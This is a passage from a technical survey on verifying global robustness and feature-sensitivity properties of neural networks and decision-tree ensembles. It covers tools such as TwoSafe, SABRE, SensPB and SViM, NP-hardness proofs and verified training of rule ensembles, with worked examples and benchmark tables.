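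These bounds cover every possible image, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would accept a restriction to meaningful images, but they point out that such images generally have no formal description. The guarantee therefore holds for real images, but it may require more confidence than those images need. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those obtained by testing images from a dataset. The bounds alone don't show whether the dataset images missed counterexamples that could occur in practice or the worst counterexamples are images that nobody would ever submit.

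A difference between raw scores has no fixed scale, so a bound of 10 may be strict for one network and lax for another. In their 2024 work, Athavale and colleagues instead measured confidence as a probability, calculated by the softmax function:

pⱼ = e^(yⱼ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₙ))

where y₁ to yₙ are the scores. Their property applies to every pair of close inputs of which at least one has a probability above a threshold. The definition of "close" can also allow a protected attribute such as gender to change, so the same property covers fairness.

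Existing verifiers did not support softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with straight-line approximations and ran two copies of the network through the verifier Marabou. They tested only networks with up to 15 ReLU units. Their approximation also becomes less accurate as the number of classes grows. With five classes, the error in the probability can reach 0.40, enough to produce counterexamples that the real network does not have.

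### Following the difference between two inputs

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, reach larger networks by tracking the difference between the two copies directly. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. Their tool, TwoSafe, writes the two inputs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them separately. Subtracting gives x − x′ = 0.05(b − c), which is always between −0.1 and 0.1. The formulas cover exactly the pairs that the property compares.

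A zonotope is a set described in this way, by a centre and a list of terms that each range from −1 to 1. TwoSafe passes one zonotope through the network for each input and a third for their difference. It updates the difference directly at each layer instead of reconstructing it from two separate ranges. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it halves the range of a term such as a or b. Cutting the input range in two would be unsound because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

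TwoSafe checks confidence by testing whether the leading score exceeds each of the others by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Every input with a class probability above τ meets this condition, because every other class then has a probability below 1 − τ. For τ = 0.9, the required lead is about 2.2. The condition is exact for two classes, but with five classes, a lead of 2.2 over each of the others gives a probability of only 9/13, or 69%. TwoSafe may therefore check some inputs on which the classifier is less confident than the property requires. This keeps its proofs sound but makes some of them harder.

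The 2026 work also introduces a weaker, symmetric property, which applies only when the network is confident about both inputs. The original property applies even if it is confident about only one. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered version "cat" with 60%. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the original property. The new property allows it, because a user who rejects predictions below 80% would never act on "cat".

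A network with a single number x as input can satisfy the symmetric property but fail the asymmetric one. Suppose its scores for two classes are x and 0, with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The network is confident only when x is above 1.099 or below −1.099. These regions are about 2.2 apart, so no two confident inputs within 1.5 of each other have different labels, and the symmetric property holds. The asymmetric property fails because 1.1 is a confident input and −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, gets the other label.

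For a classifier that returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or lower, the symmetric property is equivalent to Leino and colleagues' definition. Leino and colleagues obtain the guarantee by using a Lipschitz bound to calculate where to abstain, whereas TwoSafe takes a fixed confidence threshold and tries to prove that it is high enough.

The table gives some results. Each problem had a time limit of two hours. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam, classify particles at CERN, issue collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) and recognise human activities from wearable sensors.

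| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Confidence threshold | Time to prove asymmetric property | Time to prove symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.45 s | 1.99 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no result | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | 10.75 s |
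| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.50 s | 7.24 s |

The 2024 method proved only the bar exam results and ran out of memory every time on the activity network. But the number of ReLU units does not determine the difficulty on its own, since the largest network in the table took far less time than ACAS Xu. The largest network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to help verification. At a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property on this network.

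A proof can also be vacuous, meaning that the property holds only because no input reaches the confidence threshold. Dividing all of a network's scores by a large enough number causes this, because it keeps every label the same but pushes every confidence towards an even split between the classes. TwoSafe therefore searches for at least one input above the threshold. It found one on every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous. Those proofs also cover only part of the feature space, because the experiment restricts three of the five inputs to narrow ranges.

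### Limiting the change in score

Izza and Marques-Silva attribute another definition to Reluplex, a neural network verifier from 2017. Under this definition, the scores of any two inputs at most ε apart may differ by at most δ. It resembles the small-neighbourhood property, but without the scaling by standard deviations.

A continuous score can satisfy this condition while the label changes, so the impossibility proof does not apply. The one-feature classifier satisfies it with ε = δ = 0.001, since its score changes by at most 0.000932 over that distance. Yet the label changes from 0 to 1 between the inputs 0.694 and 0.695, whose scores are about −0.0006 and 0.0004.

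The property suits networks whose output is used directly, such as one that sets the acceleration in a cruise control system. With a classifier, a user who can see the scores can still derive a guarantee about the label. If no class's score can change by more than δ, the label is stable for every input whose leading score is more than 2δ ahead of the others, because no other class can overtake it.

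*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks this property for one output at a time. Its tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between matching neurons in two copies of a network. Suppose the difference between the inputs to two matching ReLU units is between −1 and 1. Straight-line bounds over this whole range allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when the inputs are equal. SABRE handles positive and negative differences separately, so the bounds in each case show that equal inputs give equal outputs.

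This split does not remove all the error. If one unit's input is 1 greater than the other's, its output may be anywhere from 0 to 1 greater, depending on the values of the two inputs. SABRE never splits on the value of a single unit's input, so it may fail to reach an answer even with unlimited time.

Fukuda and colleagues tried 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, allowing between seven minutes and two hours for each. RaVeN, an existing method that does not split problems, solved 115. SABRE solved another 204, for a total of 319, or 39%. Splitting on differences was usually better than splitting on single neurons, but not for the network trained on CIFAR-10. On that network, SABRE solved 23 of the problems that RaVeN had not solved, while two versions that split on single neurons solved 28 and 31.

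Four of the five networks are image classifiers. Each has at least twice as many neurons as any network in the TwoSafe experiments, but their proofs cover far less of the feature space. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, both inputs must be within 2/256 to 12/256 of a chosen image in every pixel value. A proof covers all close pairs inside that small box, but not images outside it. The activity network's proofs, in contrast, cover the full range of all 561 inputs.

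### What a user can conclude about one new input

The three repairs give different guarantees for the same input. The table applies them to the one-feature classifier with ε = 0.1, for three new inputs that the original classifier labels 1.

| New input | Abstention | Confidence in label 1 of at least 0.0932 | Score change of at most 0.0932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | No prediction | No guarantee | Score stays between −0.088 and 0.098, so the label may change |
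| 0.76 | Label 1; no input within 0.1 gets label 0, but some get ⊥ | No guarantee | Score stays between −0.032 and 0.154, so the label may change |
| 0.90 | Label 1, and so does every input within 0.1 | Every input within 0.1 gets label 1 | Score stays above 0.098, so the label cannot change |

The repairs treat the input 0.76 differently. An attacker can move it to 0.66, where the original classifier predicts 0 and the abstaining one returns ⊥. Abstention therefore stops the attacker from getting the wrong label, but not from blocking a decision. In malware detection, this protection is enough if someone inspects the files on which the detector abstains, but the attacker succeeds if the system lets them through.

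The repairs also differ in what the user needs to know. With abstention, the user needs only the predicted label, because any label other than ⊥ carries the guarantee. With a confidence condition, the user must see the confidence and know the proven threshold. With a score bound, the user needs the scores of all the classes and must do a calculation.

None of the three repairs determines how often a new input will fall in the part of the feature space that the guarantee doesn't cover. The abstaining classifier, for example, gives no prediction on an interval of length 0.1. This affects one in ten inputs if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but almost none if they cluster below 0.4 and above 0.8. Probabilistic versions of global robustness include this frequency in the definition of the property.

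## Stability when a fixed set of features may change

The impossibility proof joins two inputs with different labels by a path of small steps that may change any feature. If only a fixed set F of features may change, no such path exists between inputs that differ outside F. A classifier can therefore assign different labels using only the features outside F, and changes of any size to the features in F will not affect its labels. It does not have to abstain or limit the guarantee to confident predictions.

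The drawback is that such a classifier cannot use the features in F to choose a label. More flexible definitions allow F some influence, up to a set limit.

### Tolerance and sensitivity

For feature-subset stability, Chen and colleagues let the score change by up to c for each feature in F that differs between x and x′. Their property holds for a set of features whenever it holds for each feature separately, because x can be changed into x′ one feature at a time. Each step moves the score by at most c, so k steps move it by at most kc. A verifier can therefore check the features one by one.

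Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, instead define violations of stability, calling a classifier F-sensitive if two inputs that differ only in F get different labels. They illustrate a weakness of this definition with two trees that together recommend television shows. Changing the third feature of one input from 14 to 17 raises its score from −1.1 to 0.7, and so raises the probability of a "yes" from 25% to 67%. Changing the first feature of another input from 6 to 8 lowers its score from 10.1 to −9.9, so an almost certain "yes" becomes an almost certain "no". Both changes flip the label, but the second is far more worrying.

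A confidence gap g separates the two cases. A classifier is (g,F)-sensitive if there are two inputs x and x′ such that:

- all features outside F are equal,
- p(x) ≥ 0.5 + g, and
- p(x′) ≤ 0.5 − g.

The first pair of inputs in the television example meets these conditions only for g up to about 0.168, while the second pair meets them for almost any g below 0.5.

If changing the features in F never moves the probability by more than a tolerance c, and c is less than 2g, then the classifier is not (g,F)-sensitive. A pair that made it sensitive would have probabilities at least 2g apart.

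The converse fails because a tolerance also restricts changes that do not affect the label. Suppose changes to F can move a classifier's probability anywhere between 0.55 and 0.95, but never outside that range. The label is always 1, so the classifier is not (g,F)-sensitive for any g. But for g = 0.15, the probability can change by 0.4, which is more than 2g = 0.3.

The same argument works for raw scores. A probability of at least 0.5 + g corresponds to a score of at least

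δ = ln((0.5 + g)/(0.5 − g))

and a probability of at most 0.5 − g to a score of at most −δ. A tolerance below 2δ on the score therefore rules out (g,F)-sensitivity. This makes it easier to interpret the constants that Chen and colleagues chose. For a single feature, their constant of 0.1 for cryptojacking rules out every gap above 0.0125, so only borderline labels can flip. Their constant of 8 for the Twitter tasks rules out only gaps above 0.482, which means flips from over 98.2% to under 1.8%.

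A tool cannot check the confidence gap one feature at a time, as it can the tolerance. Let the score be f₁ + f₂ − 1, where the features f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1. With δ = 1, a violation requires one input with a score of 1 and another with a score of −1. Changing one feature moves the score by only 1, but changing both from 1 to 0 moves it from 1 to −1. The classifier is sensitive to the pair but to neither feature alone, so a tool has to test F as a whole.

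### Zero tolerance

With c = 0 and no limit on the changes, a classifier satisfies feature-subset stability only if its score does not depend on F. Setting the features in F to the same fixed values, such as 0, in every input changes only F, so each input keeps its score. The score can therefore be computed from the features outside F. Conversely, any score that depends only on those features satisfies the property with c = 0.

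The model may still test features in F, as long as the tests don't affect the result. For example, a tree may test x₁ at the root and have identical branches on both sides. A developer can get the same guarantee more simply by deleting the features in F from the data before training.

If only the label has to stay the same, the score may vary with the features in F, but the label cannot depend on them. Limiting the size of the changes does not remove this restriction when the features in F take real values in intervals, because the impossibility proof then applies to those values. To let F influence decisions, a developer has to accept a positive tolerance or a positive confidence gap.

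### The example tree

The tree that Calzavara and colleagues use is sensitive to both of its features, but in different ways. If F contains only x₁, changing x₁ can flip the label only when x₂ is above 5 and at most 8, as the monotonicity test showed. For example, the tree labels (9, 7) as −1 and (12, 7) as +1.

Now let F contain only x₂. Changing x₂ can flip the label at every value of x₁. When x₁ is at most 10, raising x₂ from 5 to 6 changes the label from +1 to −1. When x₁ is above 10, raising x₂ from 8 to 9 does the same.

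If the labels serve as scores, the logistic function turns +1 into a probability of 73.1% and −1 into 26.9%. Whichever of the two features F contains, the tree is then (g,F)-sensitive for every g up to 0.231 and for no larger g, and the smallest tolerance it satisfies is 2. Neither number shows that x₁ matters only in a narrow band. Capturing that requires counting the sensitive regions, as Naik and colleagues do, or knowing which inputs are likely.

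### Comparison with local robustness

Local robustness usually concerns small changes to all the features of one input, so it neither implies feature-subset stability nor follows from it.

The tree's label at (12, 4) stays +1 however far x₁ moves, but the tree is sensitive to x₁ because of inputs such as (12, 7). A test set with no inputs whose x₂ is between 5 and 8 would not reveal this sensitivity. A tree that tests only whether x₂ is at most 5 is not sensitive to x₁, but it is unstable at (12, 5), where a tiny increase in x₂ changes the label.

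### Protected attributes

F can also contain protected attributes, such as sex or race. An F-sensitive classifier then gives different decisions to two people who differ only in those attributes. Ahmad and colleagues note that earlier work used this condition to define fairness, sometimes under the name "causal discrimination". They prefer "sensitivity" because the condition concerns the influence of features and because fairness has many competing definitions.

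Individual fairness is broader than F-insensitivity. It requires that similar people get similar decisions, so someone has to choose a measure of similarity. F-insensitivity covers only people who are identical outside F, so it does not restrict how a bank treats two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar. It also permits indirect discrimination, because a classifier that ignores race can still use a postcode that is closely related to race.

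A counterexample may also involve a person who could not exist. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier with two features, sex and pregnancy, that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Women get 1 whether or not they are pregnant, so pregnancy changes the output only for men, from 0 to 1. Cooper and Amgoud assume that only women can be pregnant, which rules out pregnant men. The classifier is therefore sensitive to pregnancy on the full feature space but not among the people it could receive.

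### Abductive explanations

Cooper and Amgoud instead study which feature values are enough to explain one of the classifier's decisions. A weak abductive explanation of the label at x is a set of x's feature values such that every input with those values gets the same label as x. It is an abductive explanation if no proper subset of it is also a weak abductive explanation.

At (12, 4), x₂ = 4 is an abductive explanation of the label +1 because every point with x₂ = 4 has that label. At (12, 7), the explanation needs both values, because x₂ = 7 alone allows (9, 7) and x₁ = 12 alone allows (12, 9), and both of those points have the label −1.

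An explanation fixes features at the values they have in one input, whereas insensitivity must hold for all values. A classifier is therefore insensitive to F exactly when, at every input, the values of the features outside F form a weak abductive explanation. For F = {x₁}, this condition holds at (12, 4) but fails at (12, 7), so the tree is sensitive to x₁.

Even for one input, testing whether a set of values is a weak abductive explanation is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general, which means that finding an input that refutes it is NP-complete.

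### Why ensembles are hard to check

Sensitivity is easy to check for a single tree. A program compares every pair of leaves with different labels and tests whether their ranges overlap in every feature outside F. If they do for some pair, the program can pick an input from each leaf, with the same values outside F, as a counterexample. A tree with L leaves has fewer than L² such pairs.

In an ensemble, each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the number of combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Ahmad and colleagues proved that checking sensitivity to one feature is NP-hard for ensembles of trees of depth 3, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

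Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with up to three alternatives. They build a tree for each clause that adds a small positive amount to the score if the clause holds and −1 if it fails. They choose the amounts so that the total is positive only when every clause holds. They then add a clause containing only a new variable. Switching this variable off always makes the total negative. Switching it on makes the total positive only if the other variables satisfy all the original clauses. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to the new variable exactly when the original problem has a solution.

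Each alternative in a clause needs its own test, so the proof needs trees of depth 3. A fast algorithm exists for clauses with two alternatives, so the same method cannot prove hardness for depth 2. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a different proof of hardness that works even for trees with a single test.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem: given a list of integers and a target k, do some of the integers add up to exactly k? Take the integers 2, 3 and 7 and the target 5. The corresponding ensemble has four features, each 0 or 1, and four trees:

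- The first tree adds 2 to the score if f₁ = 1, and otherwise adds 0.
- The second tree adds 3 if f₂ = 1, and otherwise adds 0.
- The third tree adds 7 if f₃ = 1, and otherwise adds 0.
- The fourth tree adds −5.5 if f′ = 0 and −4.5 if f′ = 1.

Each setting of the first three features selects a subset of the integers. The label is 1 if the total score is positive and 0 if it is negative. To check sensitivity to f′, compare the two scores for each subset:

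| Integers selected | Sum | Score if f′ = 0 | Score if f′ = 1 | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −5.5 | −4.5 | No |
| 2 | 2 | −3.5 | −2.5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | No |
| 2, 3 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 2, 7 | 9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | No |
| 3, 7 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | No |
| 2, 3, 7 | 12 | 6.5 | 7.5 | No |

The label changes only for the subset {2, 3}, whose sum is the target. With a target of 6, no subset has the right sum, so the ensemble is insensitive to f′. In general, f′ flips the label exactly when the sum lies between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5. The sum is an integer, so it must equal k. Any program that decides sensitivity can therefore solve subset-sum, which is NP-complete.

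This proof depends on large integers, because when the integers are small, a program can solve subset-sum quickly by listing every reachable sum. The depth-3 proof does not have this weakness because its leaf values are simple fractions and −1.

Because a proposed counterexample pair is easy to check, the problem is in NP as well as NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

### When depth-1 ensembles are easy

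Varshney and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for depth-1 trees when the number of features outside F is at most a fixed constant. Each tree tests only one feature, so the score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. The method has three steps:

1. For each feature in F, find its smallest and largest contribution. Adding these up gives the smallest total m and the largest total M that F can contribute.
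2. List every combination of contributions from the features outside F, and compute the sum r of each combination.
3. The ensemble is sensitive if, for some r, the score r + m is negative and the score r + M is not.

In the subset-sum example, m is −5.5 and M is −4.5, and the second step lists the eight sums in the table. With t trees and at most k features outside F, the list has on the order of tᵏ entries. This is manageable for a fixed k, but each integer added to a subset-sum problem adds another feature outside F, which doubles the list.

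Depth-1 ensembles are therefore easiest to check when every feature may change, because there is nothing to list in the second step and the program only has to test whether m is negative and M is not. But Ahmad and colleagues prove that at depth 3 the problem stays NP-hard even when F contains every feature.

### Turning the question into an integer program

An integer program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Existing solvers can search for a solution or prove that none exists. Varshney and colleagues build on an older encoding for local robustness. For each of the two inputs, they use one variable per threshold test and one per leaf. Each variable equals 1 if the input passes that test or reaches that leaf, and 0 otherwise.

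For the example tree, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ represent the tests x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 and x₂ ≤ 8, and let l₃, l₄, l₆ and l₇ represent the leaves. The constraints for one input are:

- p₂ ≤ p₃, because an input with x₂ at most 5 also has x₂ at most 8.
- l₃ + l₄ + l₆ + l₇ = 1, because the input reaches exactly one leaf.
- l₃ + l₄ = p₁, because the input goes left at the root exactly when it passes the first test.
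- l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ and l₆ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₇, so that the tests lower down agree with the leaf.

The second input has its own copy of the variables, marked with a prime, and the same constraints. Two further conditions link the copies when F = {x₁}:

- p₂ = p₂′ and p₃ = p₃′, because x₂ must be the same in both inputs.
- l₃ − l₄ + l₆ − l₇ ≥ δ and l₃′ − l₄′ + l₆′ − l₇′ ≤ −δ, because the two scores must lie on opposite sides of the confidence gap.

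The solver can satisfy all of these constraints with p₂ = 0, p₃ = 1, p₁ = 0 and p₁′ = 1. The first input then reaches leaf 6 and scores +1, and the second reaches leaf 4 and scores −1. The inputs (12, 7) and (9, 7) fit these values. A solution exists only if δ is at most 1, which again gives the limit of 0.231 on g.

Chen and colleagues' verifier checks stability with a tolerance by replacing the confidence gap with the condition that the two scores differ by more than c.

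### Leaves that F cannot affect

The basic encoding is slow on large ensembles. Varshney and colleagues speed it up by identifying unaffected leaves, those whose path from the root has no test on F. The two inputs can differ only on F, so if the first reaches an unaffected leaf, the second reaches the same leaf. The leaf variable is therefore equal in both copies.

They also subtract the second score condition from the first, which shows that the two scores must differ by at least 2δ. Unaffected leaves contribute equally to both scores, so the affected leaves alone must account for the difference.

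The worked example has two trees with four leaves each. The only test on F sits directly above two leaves of the first tree, with values a and b. Changing F can only move an input between those two leaves, so the scores can differ by at most |a − b|. If this is less than 2δ, no counterexample pair exists, whatever the values of the other six leaves.

Neither addition changes the set of solutions, because both follow from the original constraints. They save the solver from working out the same facts during its search. In tests, they made the solver up to ten times faster. The condition on the total difference produced most of this speedup, and adding the equalities for individual leaves gave little further speedup.

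In a last change, Varshney and colleagues have the solver maximise the difference between the scores. Any solution would settle the question, but this goal helps the solver choose where to search next. Their tool, SViM, can replace this goal with one that favours realistic inputs.

### A pseudo-Boolean encoding

Ahmad and colleagues' earlier tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, in which every variable is 0 or 1. It has variables for the threshold tests and for every node that an input visits, again in two copies.

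Leaf values are real numbers, so SensPB multiplies them by a precision factor α and rounds them to integers. It rounds up for the input that must score high and down for the input that must score low. This rounding can introduce false solutions but never removes a real one, so if the solver finds no solution, the classifier is not (g,F)-sensitive.

If it does find one, each score may miss its target by up to (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees. In the experiments, α was ten times the number of trees, so the possible error for 100 trees is about 0.1. With g = 0.15, the target score is 0.619, so one actual score is at least 0.518 and the other is at most −0.518. The labels still differ, but the guaranteed gap shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.127. A larger α reduces the error, and on one model, raising α from 100 to one million had little effect on the run time.

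### Run times

Ahmad and colleagues tested SensPB on ensembles trained with XGBoost, a widely used training program. They checked one feature at a time, with g = 0.15 and a one-hour time limit. They compared SensPB with an encoding for a general logic solver and with Veritas, a program by Devos and colleagues that searches for the largest difference in score. The table gives average times per feature.

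| Model | Trees | Features | SensPB | Logic solver | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 9 | 5.8 s | 57.2 s | 198.1 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 8 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346.2 s |
| MNIST, two classes | 50 | 784 | 14.9 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| IJCNN | 60 | 23 | 330.7 s | over 1 hour | out of memory |
| Higgs | 100 | 28 | 1,188 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 10 | 16.5 s | over 1 hour | not tested |

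The comparison with Veritas is slightly uneven, because finding the largest difference is harder than finding one that is large enough. The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty. The synthetic ensemble has twice as many trees as the Higgs model, but SensPB took about one seventieth of the time on it. On IJCNN and Higgs, SensPB ran out of time for at least one feature.

The confidence gap also affects run time. In a separate test on the IJCNN model, the run time rose from 16 seconds at g = 0.15 to 1,100 seconds at g = 0.4. Pairs with a wide gap are rarer, so the solver may have to search longer to find one or to prove that none exists.

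Varshney and colleagues evaluated SViM on 36 ensembles. They describe the largest as having up to 800 trees of depth 8, but the ensembles with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with depth 8 had 60 trees.

The experiments comprised 1,290 checks on two-class models, each run on a single processor core with a one-hour limit. The gaps were 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These are presumably differences in score, since a gap in probability must be below 0.5, and would correspond to probabilities of about 62%, 73% and 82%. SViM finished every check, while SensPB timed out on 205 and the older integer program on 153. On checks that took at least a second, SViM was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as the older program.

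SViM also handles more than two classes, where each predicted class must be at least g times as probable as every other class. It finished all 538 of these checks, while the older integer program timed out on 256. For a ten-class model of clothing images, SViM averaged 119 seconds and the older program averaged 5,668, with each timeout counted as two hours. For a small model of wine quality, the averages were almost equal, at 3.83 and 3.89 seconds.

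Varshney and colleagues let up to five features vary at once, and SViM's checks became faster as the number grew. The solver has to search over the values of the features outside F, and a larger F leaves fewer of those features.

### What the checks found

Many of the models were sensitive to single features. For each of the eight features in the Cod-RNA model, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing that feature alone could move some input's predicted probability from about 65% or more to about 35% or less. For an ensemble trained on Adult, a public dataset about people's incomes, SViM found two people who differed only in sex and got different labels.

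Some of the benchmark models were trained to resist small changes to their inputs. On the breast cancer data, 4 of the 11 features could flip a label in the ordinary model, and 2 could in the robust one. The robust diabetes model was sensitive to 4 of its 9 features. Training against small changes does not by itself protect a classifier from large changes to one feature, so developers who need feature-subset stability have to train for it directly.

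## Training classifiers to satisfy global properties

Chen and colleagues train a classifier to satisfy a global property by alternating between two steps. First, a "booster" adds rules that make the classifier more accurate, even if those rules violate the property. Then a "fixer" adjusts the rules until a verifier proves that no counterexample remains.

### A classifier made of rules

Their classifier, which they call a logic ensemble, is a list of clauses. Each clause has a return value and one or more conditions that compare a feature with a threshold. If an input meets all the conditions of a clause, the clause adds its return value to the score. Otherwise it adds 0.

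Any decision tree can be written this way, with one clause per leaf. The example tree becomes:

- If x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 5, add R₃ = 1.
- If x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 5, add R₄ = −1.
- If x₁ > 10 and x₂ ≤ 8, add R₆ = 1.
- If x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 8, add R₇ = −1.

The clauses of a logic ensemble, unlike the leaves of a decision tree, may overlap or leave gaps, so training can change a threshold in one clause without changing it in the others.

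### The training loop

Training runs for a fixed number of rounds, each of which goes as follows:

1. The booster uses XGBoost to add one tree, which it converts into clauses.
2. The verifier looks for two inputs that violate a required property, using an integer program with two copies of the variables. If it proves that there are none, the round is over.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the fixer notes which clauses each of the two inputs satisfies. It then writes the violated requirement as a constraint on the return values of those clauses.
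4. The fixer retrains the classifier for one pass over the training data, subject to the new constraint and all earlier ones, and goes back to step 2.

The constraint also covers every other pair of inputs that satisfies the same two sets of clauses, because each such pair has the same two scores.

Retraining uses gradient descent, which needs a score that changes smoothly, but a condition switches abruptly between true and false. During training, the fixer therefore replaces each condition with a steep curve from 0 to 1. After each gradient step, it moves the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy all the constraints. It restores the sharp conditions before the next check so that the verifier examines the classifier that will be used.

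Finding the nearest permitted values requires the permitted scores to form a convex set, meaning that any combination of scores between two permitted ones is also permitted. The high-confidence property fails this condition because it allows a large drop from a low score but not from a high one. Chen and colleagues therefore impose the stricter rule that no score may drop by more than 3.89. Similarly, a developer who wants to rule out (g,F)-sensitivity would have to train for a tolerance instead.

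### One round on the example tree

Suppose the example tree must be stable in x₁ with a tolerance of 1. The verifier finds the inputs (9, 7) and (12, 7), which score R₄ = −1 and R₆ = 1. They differ only in x₁, but their scores differ by 2, so the fixer adds the constraint |R₆ − R₄| ≤ 1.

If we leave out the gradient step, the nearest values that satisfy the constraint are R₄ = −0.5 and R₆ = 0.5. The verifier then checks the tree again:

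| Range of x₂ | Score when x₁ is at most 10 | Score when x₁ is above 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 5, at most 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| above 8 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

No difference exceeds 1, so the property now holds for every input. The repair lowered the tree's confidence at (9, 7) but left all the labels unchanged, so changing x₁ can still flip the label there.

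With a tolerance of 0.5, the fixer needs a constraint for each row of the table, and the return values R₃, R₄, R₆ and R₇ become 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. With a tolerance of 0, all four values have to be equal, which makes the tree useless. Lowering the threshold of 8 to 5 would be better, because the score would then depend only on x₂. The fixer cannot use this solution because it keeps the constraint R₄ = R₆ even after the thresholds move. Accuracy can recover only if the booster later adds a tree that tests x₂ alone.

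### What holds when training ends

Training returns a classifier only after the verifier has proved that every required property holds for all inputs. The guarantee depends on this proof because the constraints cover only the counterexamples found so far.

Chen and colleagues state that the algorithm always terminates. With K clauses, there are at most 2ᴷ different sets of clauses that an input can satisfy. Each constraint permanently prevents a violation by one pair of these sets, so the algorithm must eventually run out of pairs, though this could take an enormous number of passes. The argument does not apply to neural networks, whose scores are not sums over a fixed list of clauses. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that this kind of repair terminates for some simpler models and that it may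 not terminate in a general setting, but they leave the question open for neural networks.

The algorithm reports failure if the constraints contradict each other. The five properties of Chen and colleagues cannot cause this failure, because setting every return value to 0 satisfies all the constraints. The risk is that the classifier loses accuracy in satisfying the properties.

Training is also slow, mainly because of the search for counterexamples. The median time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for Twitter accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about one minute for ordinary XGBoost models.

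### Which existing models failed

The cryptojacking dataset has 4,000 web pages with 7 features each, the account dataset has 40,000 accounts with 15 features, and the spam-link dataset has 422,672 examples with 25 features. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers with three kinds of existing model:

- Standard models: XGBoost and a neural network, trained only for accuracy.
- Monotone models: XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, and linear models and neural networks designed to be monotone.
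- Robust models: neural networks trained with DL2, a method that attacks the network during training and penalises violations near the training inputs.

They used their verifier on the tree and linear models but only ran attacks on the neural networks. For the neural networks, they could therefore refute a property but not prove it, except for monotonicity, which some networks have by design.

On both Twitter tasks, the standard models violated every property tested. The monotone models satisfied only monotonicity, except for the linear account classifier, which also satisfied the small-neighbourhood property but detected only 70.1% of spam accounts. Attacks found violations of every property in every DL2 model for spam links, and in 27 of 30 cases for accounts.

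Both XGBoost cryptojacking detectors satisfied the high-confidence property. The monotone one did so because its trees never use the only low-cost feature.

### True and false positives

The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that a classifier detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. The table gives both, in that order.

| Classifier | Twitter accounts | Spam links |
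|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no property | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 86.7% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 1.7% |
| Logic ensemble, monotonicity | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Logic ensemble, stability | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
| Logic ensemble, high confidence | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% |
| Logic ensemble, redundancy | 85.5% / 3.2% | not tested |
| Logic ensemble, small neighbourhood | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% |
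| Logic ensemble, all five | 81.6% / 2.4% | not tested |

For cryptojacking, the standard XGBoost model detected every malicious page in the test set and flagged 0.3% of benign pages. Imposing any single property left both rates unchanged, but imposing four together raised the false-positive rate to 3.2%.

Enforcing all five properties together lowers the account classifier's true positive rate by 5.4 percentage points and raises its false positive rate by 0.1 points. The share of spam accounts it misses rises from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about two fifths. The change in false positives is only about two accounts in the test set. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the classifier's smaller size, since it had six rounds of boosting instead of ten.

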